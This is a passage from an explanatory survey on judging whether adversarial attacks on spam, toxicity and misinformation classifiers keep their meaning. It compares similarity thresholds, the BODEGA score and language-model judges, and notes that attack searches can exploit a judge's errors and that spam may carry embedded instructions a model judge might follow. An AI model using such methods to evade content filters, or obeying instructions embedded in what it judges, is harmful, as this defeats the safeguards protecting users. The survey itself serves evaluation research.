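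### Chen and colleagues' spam results

Chen and colleagues tested the same attack programs on two spam collections that they had used on abuse and fake reviews. These are the ordinary attack success rates:

| Program | SpamAssassin | Enron |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| PWWS | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| SememePSO | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| DeepWordBug, milder setting | 0.1% | 0.0% |
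| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROCKET | 1.1% | 6.5% |

Nobody rated the validity of these emails, and there were very few successful attacks to rate. The balanced SpamAssassin test set has 2,066 emails, about half of them spam. Even if the researchers attacked all the spam in it, a success rate of 2.2% would have produced only about 23 successful attacks, and 0.2% would have produced two.

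The main result holds despite the missing ratings. A validity check can only lower a success rate, so no program got a working solicitation past the filter in more than 6.5% of attempts on Enron or 2.2% on SpamAssassin. The ranking of the programs is much less certain. On SpamAssassin, BERT-Attack succeeded twice as often as ROCKET, but ROCKET would be the more effective attack if BERT-Attack's emails kept their solicitation less than half as often as ROCKET's did.

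Chen and colleagues attribute the low rates partly to the difficult test conditions, since the programs received only the filter's decision, and partly to distinctive features of the tasks. One such feature may be that the ordinary emails in the Enron collection come from a few people's mailboxes, so a classifier could do well by learning what those people write about. An advertisement for teapots still doesn't look like their correspondence after it is altered. The filter might therefore resist attack without being especially good at recognizing solicitations, and it might do worse on the mail of someone who writes about teapots.

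The researchers' data preparation would also have made validity hard to rate. They kept only the body of each email, without the subject line or address. If the subject was "Your parcel is waiting" and the body was "Confirm here to arrange delivery", a rater would see a request with no pretext. The 480-word limit would leave most emails complete, since they average a little over 300 words, but a long one could lose a link at the end before any attack began.

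A spam study can avoid these problems by applying the checklist to the original emails first. If 15 of 100 originals have no usable contact left in the data, researchers can't use them to test whether an attack preserves one. They can set those 15 aside and report how many of the other 85 still pass all three questions after alteration. A program can compare the contacts, while people judge the offer and the requested action.

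### Counting customers

Spammers and phishers judge whether an email works by how many people respond to it, so researchers might measure validity the same way instead of asking raters.

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) counted responses to real spam. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that was already sending spam, and changed the links in some of the emails to lead to harmless copies of the advertised sites. The copy of an online pharmacy took no payments, so the researchers counted a visit to its purchase page as a sale. They counted 28 sales from about 350 million pharmacy emails, or one for every 12.5 million.

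Their method is a good example of a lost contact. The emails kept the pharmacy's offer and invitation, and readers responded to them as they would have to the originals. But the spammers got no customers from them because every link led to the researchers. A rater who compared everything except the web address would have judged these emails valid.

Almost everyone ignored the pharmacy emails, so a lack of response doesn't show that an alteration removed the solicitation. A response is better evidence, because someone who reads an altered advertisement and orders the product has understood the offer.

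Comparing two versions would also take an enormous number of emails. Let $p$ be the response rate for the original, and suppose that an alteration halves it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{47}{p}$$

emails of each version, if $p$ is very small. At one sale per 12.5 million emails, that is nearly 600 million of each. A controlled phishing exercise, in which an organization sends harmless test emails to its own staff and counts clicks, is far more practical. If 10% click on the original and 5% on the altered version (invented figures), about 430 people per version are enough.

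Such an exercise would have to assign the two versions at random, because response rates depend on much more than wording. Kanich and colleagues cite a newspaper's figure of 0.00036 for the response rate to one spammer's advertisements for a herbal stimulant. That is about 4,500 times the pharmacy's rate, and there is no reason to think better wording caused the difference.

The results also need separate counts for the filter and the reader. If $q$ is the chance that an email gets past the filter and $r$ is the chance that a person who receives it responds, the sender expects $q \cdot r$ responses per email. An altered version with chances $q^*$ and $r^*$ is better for the sender if

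$$q^* r^* > q\,r$$

If the filter passes 1% of the original emails and 5% of the altered ones, the sender gets more responses from the altered version as long as its response rate among people who receive it is more than a fifth of the original's. Clumsy wording may therefore be worthwhile even if it lowers the response rate. If the alteration breaks the link, $r^*$ is zero and raising $q^*$ doesn't help.

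Clicks are hard to interpret even in a well-run exercise. A click may show that the pretext worked, or only that the reader was curious about a strange email. A low click rate may mean that the request was lost from the text or that staff found the email suspicious. Asking a few recipients what they thought the sender wanted them to do would help distinguish these explanations. A count that stops after a day will also miss some responses, since about 10% of visits to the imitation pharmacy came between a week and a month after the email.

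### Why fewer replies can mean more money

More responses aren't always better for the sender either. Most people find emails that promise a share of a West African fortune comical, and Herley (2012) argues in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* that this helps the scammer.

Herley argues that the scammer has to spend time on each person who answers the first email, and most of them will never pay. He calls these people false positives, by analogy with a filter that flags innocent emails. Because so few people are likely to pay, the effort wasted on the others can easily be worth more than the money the victims bring in. An absurd story drives away nearly everyone who would otherwise drop out later. TheJournal.ie's *Why do Nigerian scammers say they are from Nigeria?* quotes a passage in which Herley says that the first email is in effect the attacker's own classifier.

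Some invented numbers show how this works. Let $R$ be the number of replies, $V$ the number of people who pay, $g$ the income from each payment and $c$ the cost of dealing with each reply. Then

$$\text{profit} = V g - R c$$

Suppose each victim pays 500 dollars and each reply costs 10 dollars' worth of time. A believable email that gets 1,000 replies and 20 payments makes no profit. An absurd one that gets 50 replies and 10 payments makes 4,500 dollars, so it is the better one to send even though it gets fewer replies and fewer payments. In another remark, quoted in Bitdefender's *The more ridiculous the Nigerian scam*, Herley likewise says that a less outlandish email would get more replies, including more from promising victims, but make less profit.

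The argument depends on $c$. If a phishing page collects passwords automatically, an extra visitor costs the sender almost nothing. With $c = 0$, the believable email earns 10,000 dollars and the absurd one 5,000, so the sender should sound as convincing as possible. Herley's point applies to frauds that need a long correspondence and does not extend to phishing in general.

His account of the victims is also open to dispute. flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a security blog's response to his paper, cites earlier research that found the victims were mainly well-educated professionals such as professors, doctors and bankers. This finding counts against the idea that the emails select gullible people, but doesn't refute it. Well-educated people can still be gullible about an inheritance, and the calculation only requires that people who answer an absurd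 email are more likely to pay than people who answer a sensible one.

Spam that tells an absurd story still has to be understandable. "I am a prince and need your help to move my gold" is hard to believe, but readers can easily understand it. If a program changes it to "I am a sovereign and want your assist to budge my bullion", some of the people who would have believed the story may no longer follow it. A rater should mark the solicitation as kept if readers can work out what the sender wants, even if they find it ridiculous, and as lost if they can't.

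## Can similarity scores and language models replace human raters?

An attack program may try thousands of versions of a message before one fools the classifier, and nobody can read them all. Many word-swapping programs therefore compute a similarity score for each version and discard those that score too low. Researchers often report the same kind of score as evidence that the finished texts kept their meaning, and some now use a language model to judge this instead.

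### How a program compares two sentences

An encoder, the kind of model that produces sentence embeddings, turns the original message into a list of numbers $e$ and the altered one into another list $e^*$. The program multiplies each number in $e$ by its counterpart in $e^*$ and adds up the products, which gives $e \cdot e^*$. It then divides by the magnitudes of the two lists (the magnitude $\|e\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers):

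$$\text{sim}(x, x^*) = \frac{e \cdot e^*}{\|e\|\,\|e^*\|}$$

The result, called the cosine similarity, equals 1 if the two lists are proportional and falls as they diverge. The program keeps the altered message only if the similarity reaches a threshold, such as 0.9.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, give an example in which an attack changes "best" to "worst" in a sentence about an actor's screen work. Suppose an encoder used only three numbers, the third representing praise, and gave (6, 6, 2) for the original sentence and (6, 6, −2) for the altered one. Multiplying the matching numbers gives 36, 36 and −4, which add up to 68. Each list has a magnitude of $\sqrt{76}$, so the similarity is 68/76, or 0.89. The score is high even though praise has become criticism, because the first two numbers are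 larger and represent what the sentences still share, a ranking of an actor's work.

More generally, suppose an alteration reverses part of the embedding and leaves the rest unchanged. If the reversed part accounts for a share $w$ of the embedding's squared magnitude, the similarity is $1 - 2w$, so the altered text passes a threshold of 0.9 whenever $w$ is 5% or less. In a long message, one reversed sentence may well account for less than that.

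Like word embeddings, sentence encoders give opposites similar lists of numbers because opposites appear in similar contexts. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* points out that popular encoders learn largely by predicting words or sentences from their surroundings, and "best" and "worst" both fit the gap in "It ranks among his ___ films". In the paper's example, the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90, but only 0.89 when "tasty" replaces "good" instead, so any threshold that accepts "tasty" also accepts "bad".

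### What happens when people set the threshold

Morris and colleagues used human judgements to set the thresholds. TextFooler, one of the two programs they studied, accepted a replacement word if its embedding had a similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word's. Morris's team asked people whether swapping one word for another would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and raised this threshold to 0.9. They then tested five thresholds for whole sentences, from 0.95 to 0.99, and collected ten ratings for each of 100 texts per threshold. At 0.98, people agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. The team also added a grammar checker.

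| Reviews | Success before | Success after | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR (short film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

The ratings are out of 5. On two other tasks, where a classifier judges how two sentences relate, success fell from 94.5% to 7.2% on one and from 95.1% to 14.8% on the other.

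The word threshold accounted for most of the fall in the attack's success rate. The attack succeeded 53% to 87% of the time without the word threshold, compared with 23% to 45% without the sentence threshold. Removing the grammar checker raised the success rate by less than two percentage points.

Thresholds also affect comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's developers reported that it succeeded more often than GeneticAttack, an earlier program that required a word similarity of 0.75. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints, GeneticAttack's did slightly better, so TextFooler's published advantage came from accepting worse synonyms.

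### Valid texts that a strict threshold rejects

Strict thresholds also reject valid texts, so the 5% to 15% that remained shouldn't be treated as the true success rate. Herel and colleagues ran TextFooler on tweets with its ordinary settings and with Morris's strict ones, and had their raters compare the successful texts with the originals. On one set of hate-speech tweets, with USE as the encoder, the ordinary version succeeded 69.1% of the time, or 27.0% counting only texts that kept their meaning. The strict version succeeded 2.6% of the time, or 2.4% after the same correction.

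Almost everything the strict version produced was valid, but it found less than a tenth as many valid texts as the looser version. Real attackers don't have to meet any threshold, so 2.6% understates the classifier's weakness about as badly as 69.1% overstates it.

Herel and colleagues tried to fix the encoder instead. They trained more than 40 small classifiers on labelled data, picked the seven that worked best together, and averaged their sentence embeddings. Some of the seven had learned to recognize sentiment or emotion, so their embeddings were more likely to separate "good" from "bad". The new encoder, SPE, scores the "bad" sentence 0.63 and the "tasty" one 0.95.

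The next table shows each encoder's results for TextFooler at its ordinary settings. BERTScore compares texts word by word, using embeddings from the language model BERT.

| Encoder | Offensive tweets: success | Kept meaning | Adjusted success | Hate-speech tweets: success | Kept meaning | Adjusted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USE | 75.4% | 27% | 20.4% | 69.1% | 39% | 27.0% |
| BERTScore | 64.2% | 29% | 18.6% | 65.8% | 57% | 37.5% |
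| SPE | 68.3% | 45% | 30.7% | 65.6% | 70% | 45.9% |

SPE is clearly better, but more than half of the offensive tweets it accepted had lost their meaning. These figures are for overall meaning, and both collections include harmless tweets, so they don't show how much abuse survived. The paper's headline figure of up to 70% invalid texts understates its own results on Yelp reviews, where 92% of the texts that passed USE had lost their meaning.

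### The BODEGA score

Misinformation researchers often use a score that combines similarity with success. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) introduced it as part of BODEGA, a framework for testing classifiers of propaganda, false claims, rumours and biased news. For an original $x$ and an altered text $x^*$,

$$\text{BODEGA} = \text{Con} \times \text{Sem} \times \text{Char}$$

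Con, the confusion score, is 1 if the classifier changes its answer and 0 if it doesn't. Sem estimates similarity in meaning with BLEURT, a model made for judging machine translations, on a scale from 0 to 1. In long texts, the program pairs up the most similarly spelt sentences and averages their scores. Char measures how much of the spelling is the same:

$$\text{Char} = 1 - \frac{\text{lev}(x, x^*)}{\max(|x|, |x^*|)}$$

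Here lev is the edit distance and $|x|$ is the number of characters in $x$. An attack's overall score is the average over all attempted messages, counting each failure as 0.

Inserting "not " into the 40-character false claim "The old road bridge is closed to traffic" adds four characters, so Char is $1 - 4/44 = 0.91$, even though the new sentence means the opposite. The table compares this change with three that keep the claim, assuming that all four fool the classifier. The Sem values are invented. For the complete rewrite, Char is the average for a paraphrasing program on BODEGA's fact-checking task.

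| Alteration | Sem | Char | BODEGA score | Claim kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bridge" becomes "brigde" | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 | yes |
| "not " goes in after "is" | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.55 | no |
| 60 characters of harmless text follow | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 | yes |
| complete rewrite | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.30 | yes |

Because the BODEGA score multiplies its factors, it rewards attacks that change very little and penalizes added text and rewriting, however well the claim survives. The faithful rewrite would outscore the negated claim only if BLEURT scored the negated claim below 0.33. ROCKET, the program whose altered tweets kept nearly all their abuse, would score very low. If it adds 1,080 characters to an 80-character tweet, Char is about 0.07, and the BODEGA score can't be higher than that.

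The product also lets a high success rate offset low similarity, and vice versa. An attack that always fools the classifier with an average similarity of 0.5 scores about the same as one that succeeds half the time with almost invisible changes, even though the first may not preserve the meaning of any message.

BODEGA's designers chose BLEURT partly because its training included contradictory sentences, which should help it detect negation. They also tried other similarity models and found no decisive evidence that any was better. BLEURT's score also depends on which text is treated as the reference. *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) found significantly different scores when the original and altered sentences were swapped.

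### Do high BODEGA scores mean preserved meaning?

The designers read the 20 highest-scoring texts from each of the four tasks, all altered by BERT-Attack, and judged that 82.5% had kept their meaning. They take this to confirm the high scores. But they read only the texts that scored highest on the framework's own measure, so the figure is weak evidence about typical texts. It also varies a lot between tasks. None of the 20 propaganda sentences and only one of the biased news articles had lost its meaning, compared with five of the fact-checking texts and eight of the rumours.

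In one failure, the attack changed "1986" to "1987" in the claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is a 1986 film. Only one character changed, so the Char score stays close to 1.

The low scores need interpretation too. A program that paraphrases whole texts fooled the classifiers on 82% of news articles but got a BODEGA score of 0.00. Its average Char was 0.02, so low that the program probably returned only a fragment of each article. If so, the zero was right, but the score alone doesn't show whether a text is such a fragment or a thorough rewrite that keeps the story.

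In a 2024 contest, human ratings of preserved meaning ranked the teams in nearly the reverse order of BODEGA, the official score. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, cite this poor agreement as their reason for returning to human raters. They had two linguists compare pairs of altered texts and say which one better preserved the original meaning. The BODEGA paper had already suggested weighting the score's factors differently for each kind of text, and noted that this would require a study with human annotators.

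### A language model that scores validity

A language model can read both messages and explain what changed, which an embedding can't do. Zhou and colleagues first compared human judgements with those of GPT-4 on five word-substitution attacks:

| Program | Ordinary success | Average USE similarity | Adjusted by people | Adjusted by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 80.1% | 86.1% | 45.2% | 39.7% |
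| PWWS | 87.6% | 86.3% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| F-Alzantot | 94.3% | 85.8% | 28.8% | 35.3% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 86.5% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| BAE | 99.6% | 86.9% | 11.7% | 13.3% |

GPT-4 came within seven points of the human figure for every program. USE scores were no help in comparing the programs, because their averages differed by barely one point and BAE scored highest even though its texts had mostly lost their meaning.

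GPT-4 is too slow and expensive to run at every step of an attack, so the team trained a smaller model, AVLLM, to do the scoring. They ran three attack programs on news items and on film and business reviews, and GPT-4 gave each altered text a score from 1 (completely different meaning) to 5 (identical meaning) with a short explanation. This produced 13,700 examples. To make AVLLM, the team trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on about 12,000 of the examples and kept the rest for validation. AVLLM writes an explanation and then a score, for example 5 when "best" is changed to "top" and 1 when "best" is changed to "worst".

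AVLLM gave exactly the same score as human raters 86% of the time and came within one point 99% of the time. For GPT-4, the figures were 72% and 99%. Coming within one point is easy if most scores are low. When TextFooler altered short film reviews to fool a BERT classifier, AVLLM gave only about 17% of the successful texts a score of 3 or more. If the human-rated texts had a similar mix, a program that always answered 2 would have come within one point at least 83% of the time. The raters were five of the paper's authors, so independent raters might have agreed with AVLLM less often.

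Scores from a language model also need a threshold. On those film reviews, TextFooler's ordinary success rate was 93.9%, but it drops to 50.3% with a minimum score of 2 and to 16.0% with a minimum score of 3.

### Putting the judge inside the attack

Zhou and colleagues also built AVLLM into four attack programs, limiting them to versions with a high enough score. On short film reviews, requiring a score of at least 3 gave an average success rate of 52.3%, which fell to 37.8% after GPT-4 filtered out invalid texts. The filtered rate was 25.6% with the programs' default constraints and 3.5% with a strict USE threshold of 0.95.

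This improves on embedding thresholds, although GPT-4 may be biased towards AVLLM because it supplied AVLLM's training scores. GPT-4 still rejected 28% of the texts that AVLLM had accepted. A program that keeps searching until the judge accepts a text will find some of the judge's mistakes as well as valid texts. Larger judges can make such mistakes too. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) shows a tiny change to a text raising a judge's score from 9.3 to 10.0. The final count should therefore come from people, or from a judge that the attack program could not query.

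### Do newer judges match people?

Two studies from 2026 compared how well a language model agrees with people and how well people agree with each other. One of them, *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), used a model to check whether altered texts kept their meaning. On 150 examples, the model's kappa with two human annotators was 0.68 and 0.64, while the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.63.

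*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested a judge that looks for undesirable behaviour in AI systems' replies. The judge agreed with people on 86.7% of verdicts (kappa 0.71), and people agreed with each other on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). That gap is too small to mean much, since each annotator labelled only 30 replies and kappa for individual pairs of people ranged from 0.63 or lower to 0.93 or higher.

Language models may therefore agree with a human rater about as well as a second person does, at least on these tasks. Neither study tested disguised insults or scams. The annotators also often disagreed with each other (kappa 0.63), so a model that matches one of them still gives many ratings that the other would reject.

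When three or more people have rated the same texts, researchers can leave out one rater at a time and check whether the model or the omitted rater agrees more closely with the others. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a statistical procedure for deciding when a model may replace human annotators.

### A judge that makes the classifier's mistakes

Attack programs select texts that the target classifier gets wrong, so an automated judge that resembles the classifier will do worse on them than on ordinary texts. In the extreme case, the judge is the target classifier itself. An attack succeeds only when the classifier labels the altered message harmless, so this judge would classify every successful attack as no longer toxic, and therefore invalid. The validity-adjusted success rate would be 0% even if people found every message abusive.

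A different model will share only some of these errors, but researchers can't find the shared ones by comparing the two models. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), which describes a collection of detoxified hate speech, used a language model to check that no toxicity remained. It validated this check against a toxicity classifier and reported a kappa of 0.72. If both models had missed a disguised insult, that would have counted as agreement.

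Some models may also refuse to process hateful text. Suppose 60 of 100 successful attacks are valid. A model judging them refuses to rate the 20 most abusive, all of which are valid, and rates the rest correctly. If the researchers count refusals as "invalid", they will report 40% validity. If they drop the refusals, they will report 40 out of 80, or 50%, which is still too low because the refusals aren't a random sample. People therefore have to rate the refused texts.

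Spam often contains instructions such as "reply YES to continue", which a language model judge might also follow. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a toxicity classifier to ignore any instructions inside the comment. A spam judge needs the same warning, but it also has to check whether the altered message still contains the request.

### One message, three questions

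A capable judge can still give a useless answer if the question is too general. Zhou and colleagues ask the judge how closely the altered text matches the original in meaning. Prompts for labelling toxicity are usually about a single comment. The main prompt in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) defines a toxic comment partly by whether it would make the reader leave a discussion. The study also tries each dataset's own question about abuse, hate speech or personal attacks.

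A validity test for insults needs a more specific question, such as "Does the second message still insult the same person, about as severely? Ignore all other differences." Suppose the original is "The bake sale starts at noon. Keep away, you useless clown." The table shows how a careful reader would probably answer each question (no model produced these answers).

| Altered message | Similar meaning, 1 to 5 | Toxic? | Same person still insulted? |
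|---|---|---|---|
| "The cake fair opens at one. Keep away, you useless clown." | 3 | yes | yes |
| "The bake sale starts at noon. Come along, you lovely clown." | 2 | no | no |
| "The bake sale starts at noon. Tell Sam to keep away, the useless clown." | 4 | yes | no |

Only the message about the cake fair still insults the reader. The message about Sam has a higher similarity score, so any threshold that accepts the cake fair message also accepts the one about Sam. Both messages also pass the toxicity question. A better model wouldn't solve this problem, because these answers are correct for the questions asked.

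The specific question has to change with the task, and for spam the judge can work through the checklist for solicitations.

### Calibrating a judge against people

A researcher can use an imperfect judge if its error rates are known. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, work out the statistics for a related problem, which is showing that a language model's failure rate is below a safety limit. They tested their method on toxic comments and hate speech, among other data. Applied to validity, the procedure looks like this:

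1. Run the attack and collect every text that fools the classifier.
2. Have people rate a random sample of these texts.
3. Run the judge on the same sample. Record the share of valid texts that it accepts, $s$, and the share of invalid texts that it wrongly accepts, $f$.
4. Run the judge on the whole collection and record the share that it accepts, $o$.
5. Correct the result with $v = (o - f)/(s - f)$, the formula given earlier for mistakes by human raters.

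Suppose people rate 200 of 2,000 successful attacks and find 80 valid. The judge accepts 72 of those 80 ($s = 90\%$) and 24 of the other 120 ($f = 20\%$). It accepts 50% of all 2,000. The corrected share of valid texts is $(0.50 - 0.20)/(0.90 - 0.20)$, or about 43%.

The estimate is uncertain partly because $s$ and $f$ come from small samples. If the judge reads $n$ texts, and people found $n_1$ valid and $n_0$ invalid ones in the sample, the 95% margin is roughly

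$$\pm\frac{1.96}{s-f}\sqrt{\frac{o(1-o)}{n} + \frac{v^2\,s(1-s)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-v)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}}$$

In the example, this comes to about 7.8 percentage points. The 200 human ratings alone give an estimate of 40% with a margin of 6.8 points, so running the judge on 2,000 texts has not made the estimate more precise. Feng and colleagues prove that judge labels improve on the human sample only if the judge is good enough. With a judge that accepts 78 of the 80 valid texts and only 6 of the 120 invalid ones, the margin shrinks to about 3.7 points.

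The error rates apply only to the kind of text that people rated. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of valid texts with swapped synonyms but only 60% of valid texts with misspellings, and wrongly accepts 5% of invalid texts of either kind. If a researcher calibrates it on synonyms and then uses it on misspelt messages that are all valid, the "corrected" estimate of the share that are valid will be 61% instead of 100%. Each task and each kind of attack therefore needs its own sample. Skipping this step can cause large errors, as with TaeBench's toxicity filter, where about three-quarters of the discarded texts were probably toxic.

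People can also check the cases where the judge is most likely to be wrong. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) trained a small model on 898 conversations that people had labelled, and used it to flag the language model's doubtful verdicts for human review. The same approach could correct many verdicts on altered messages. But the flagged texts can't also serve as the calibration sample, because they are the hardest ones and would make the judge seem less accurate than it is.
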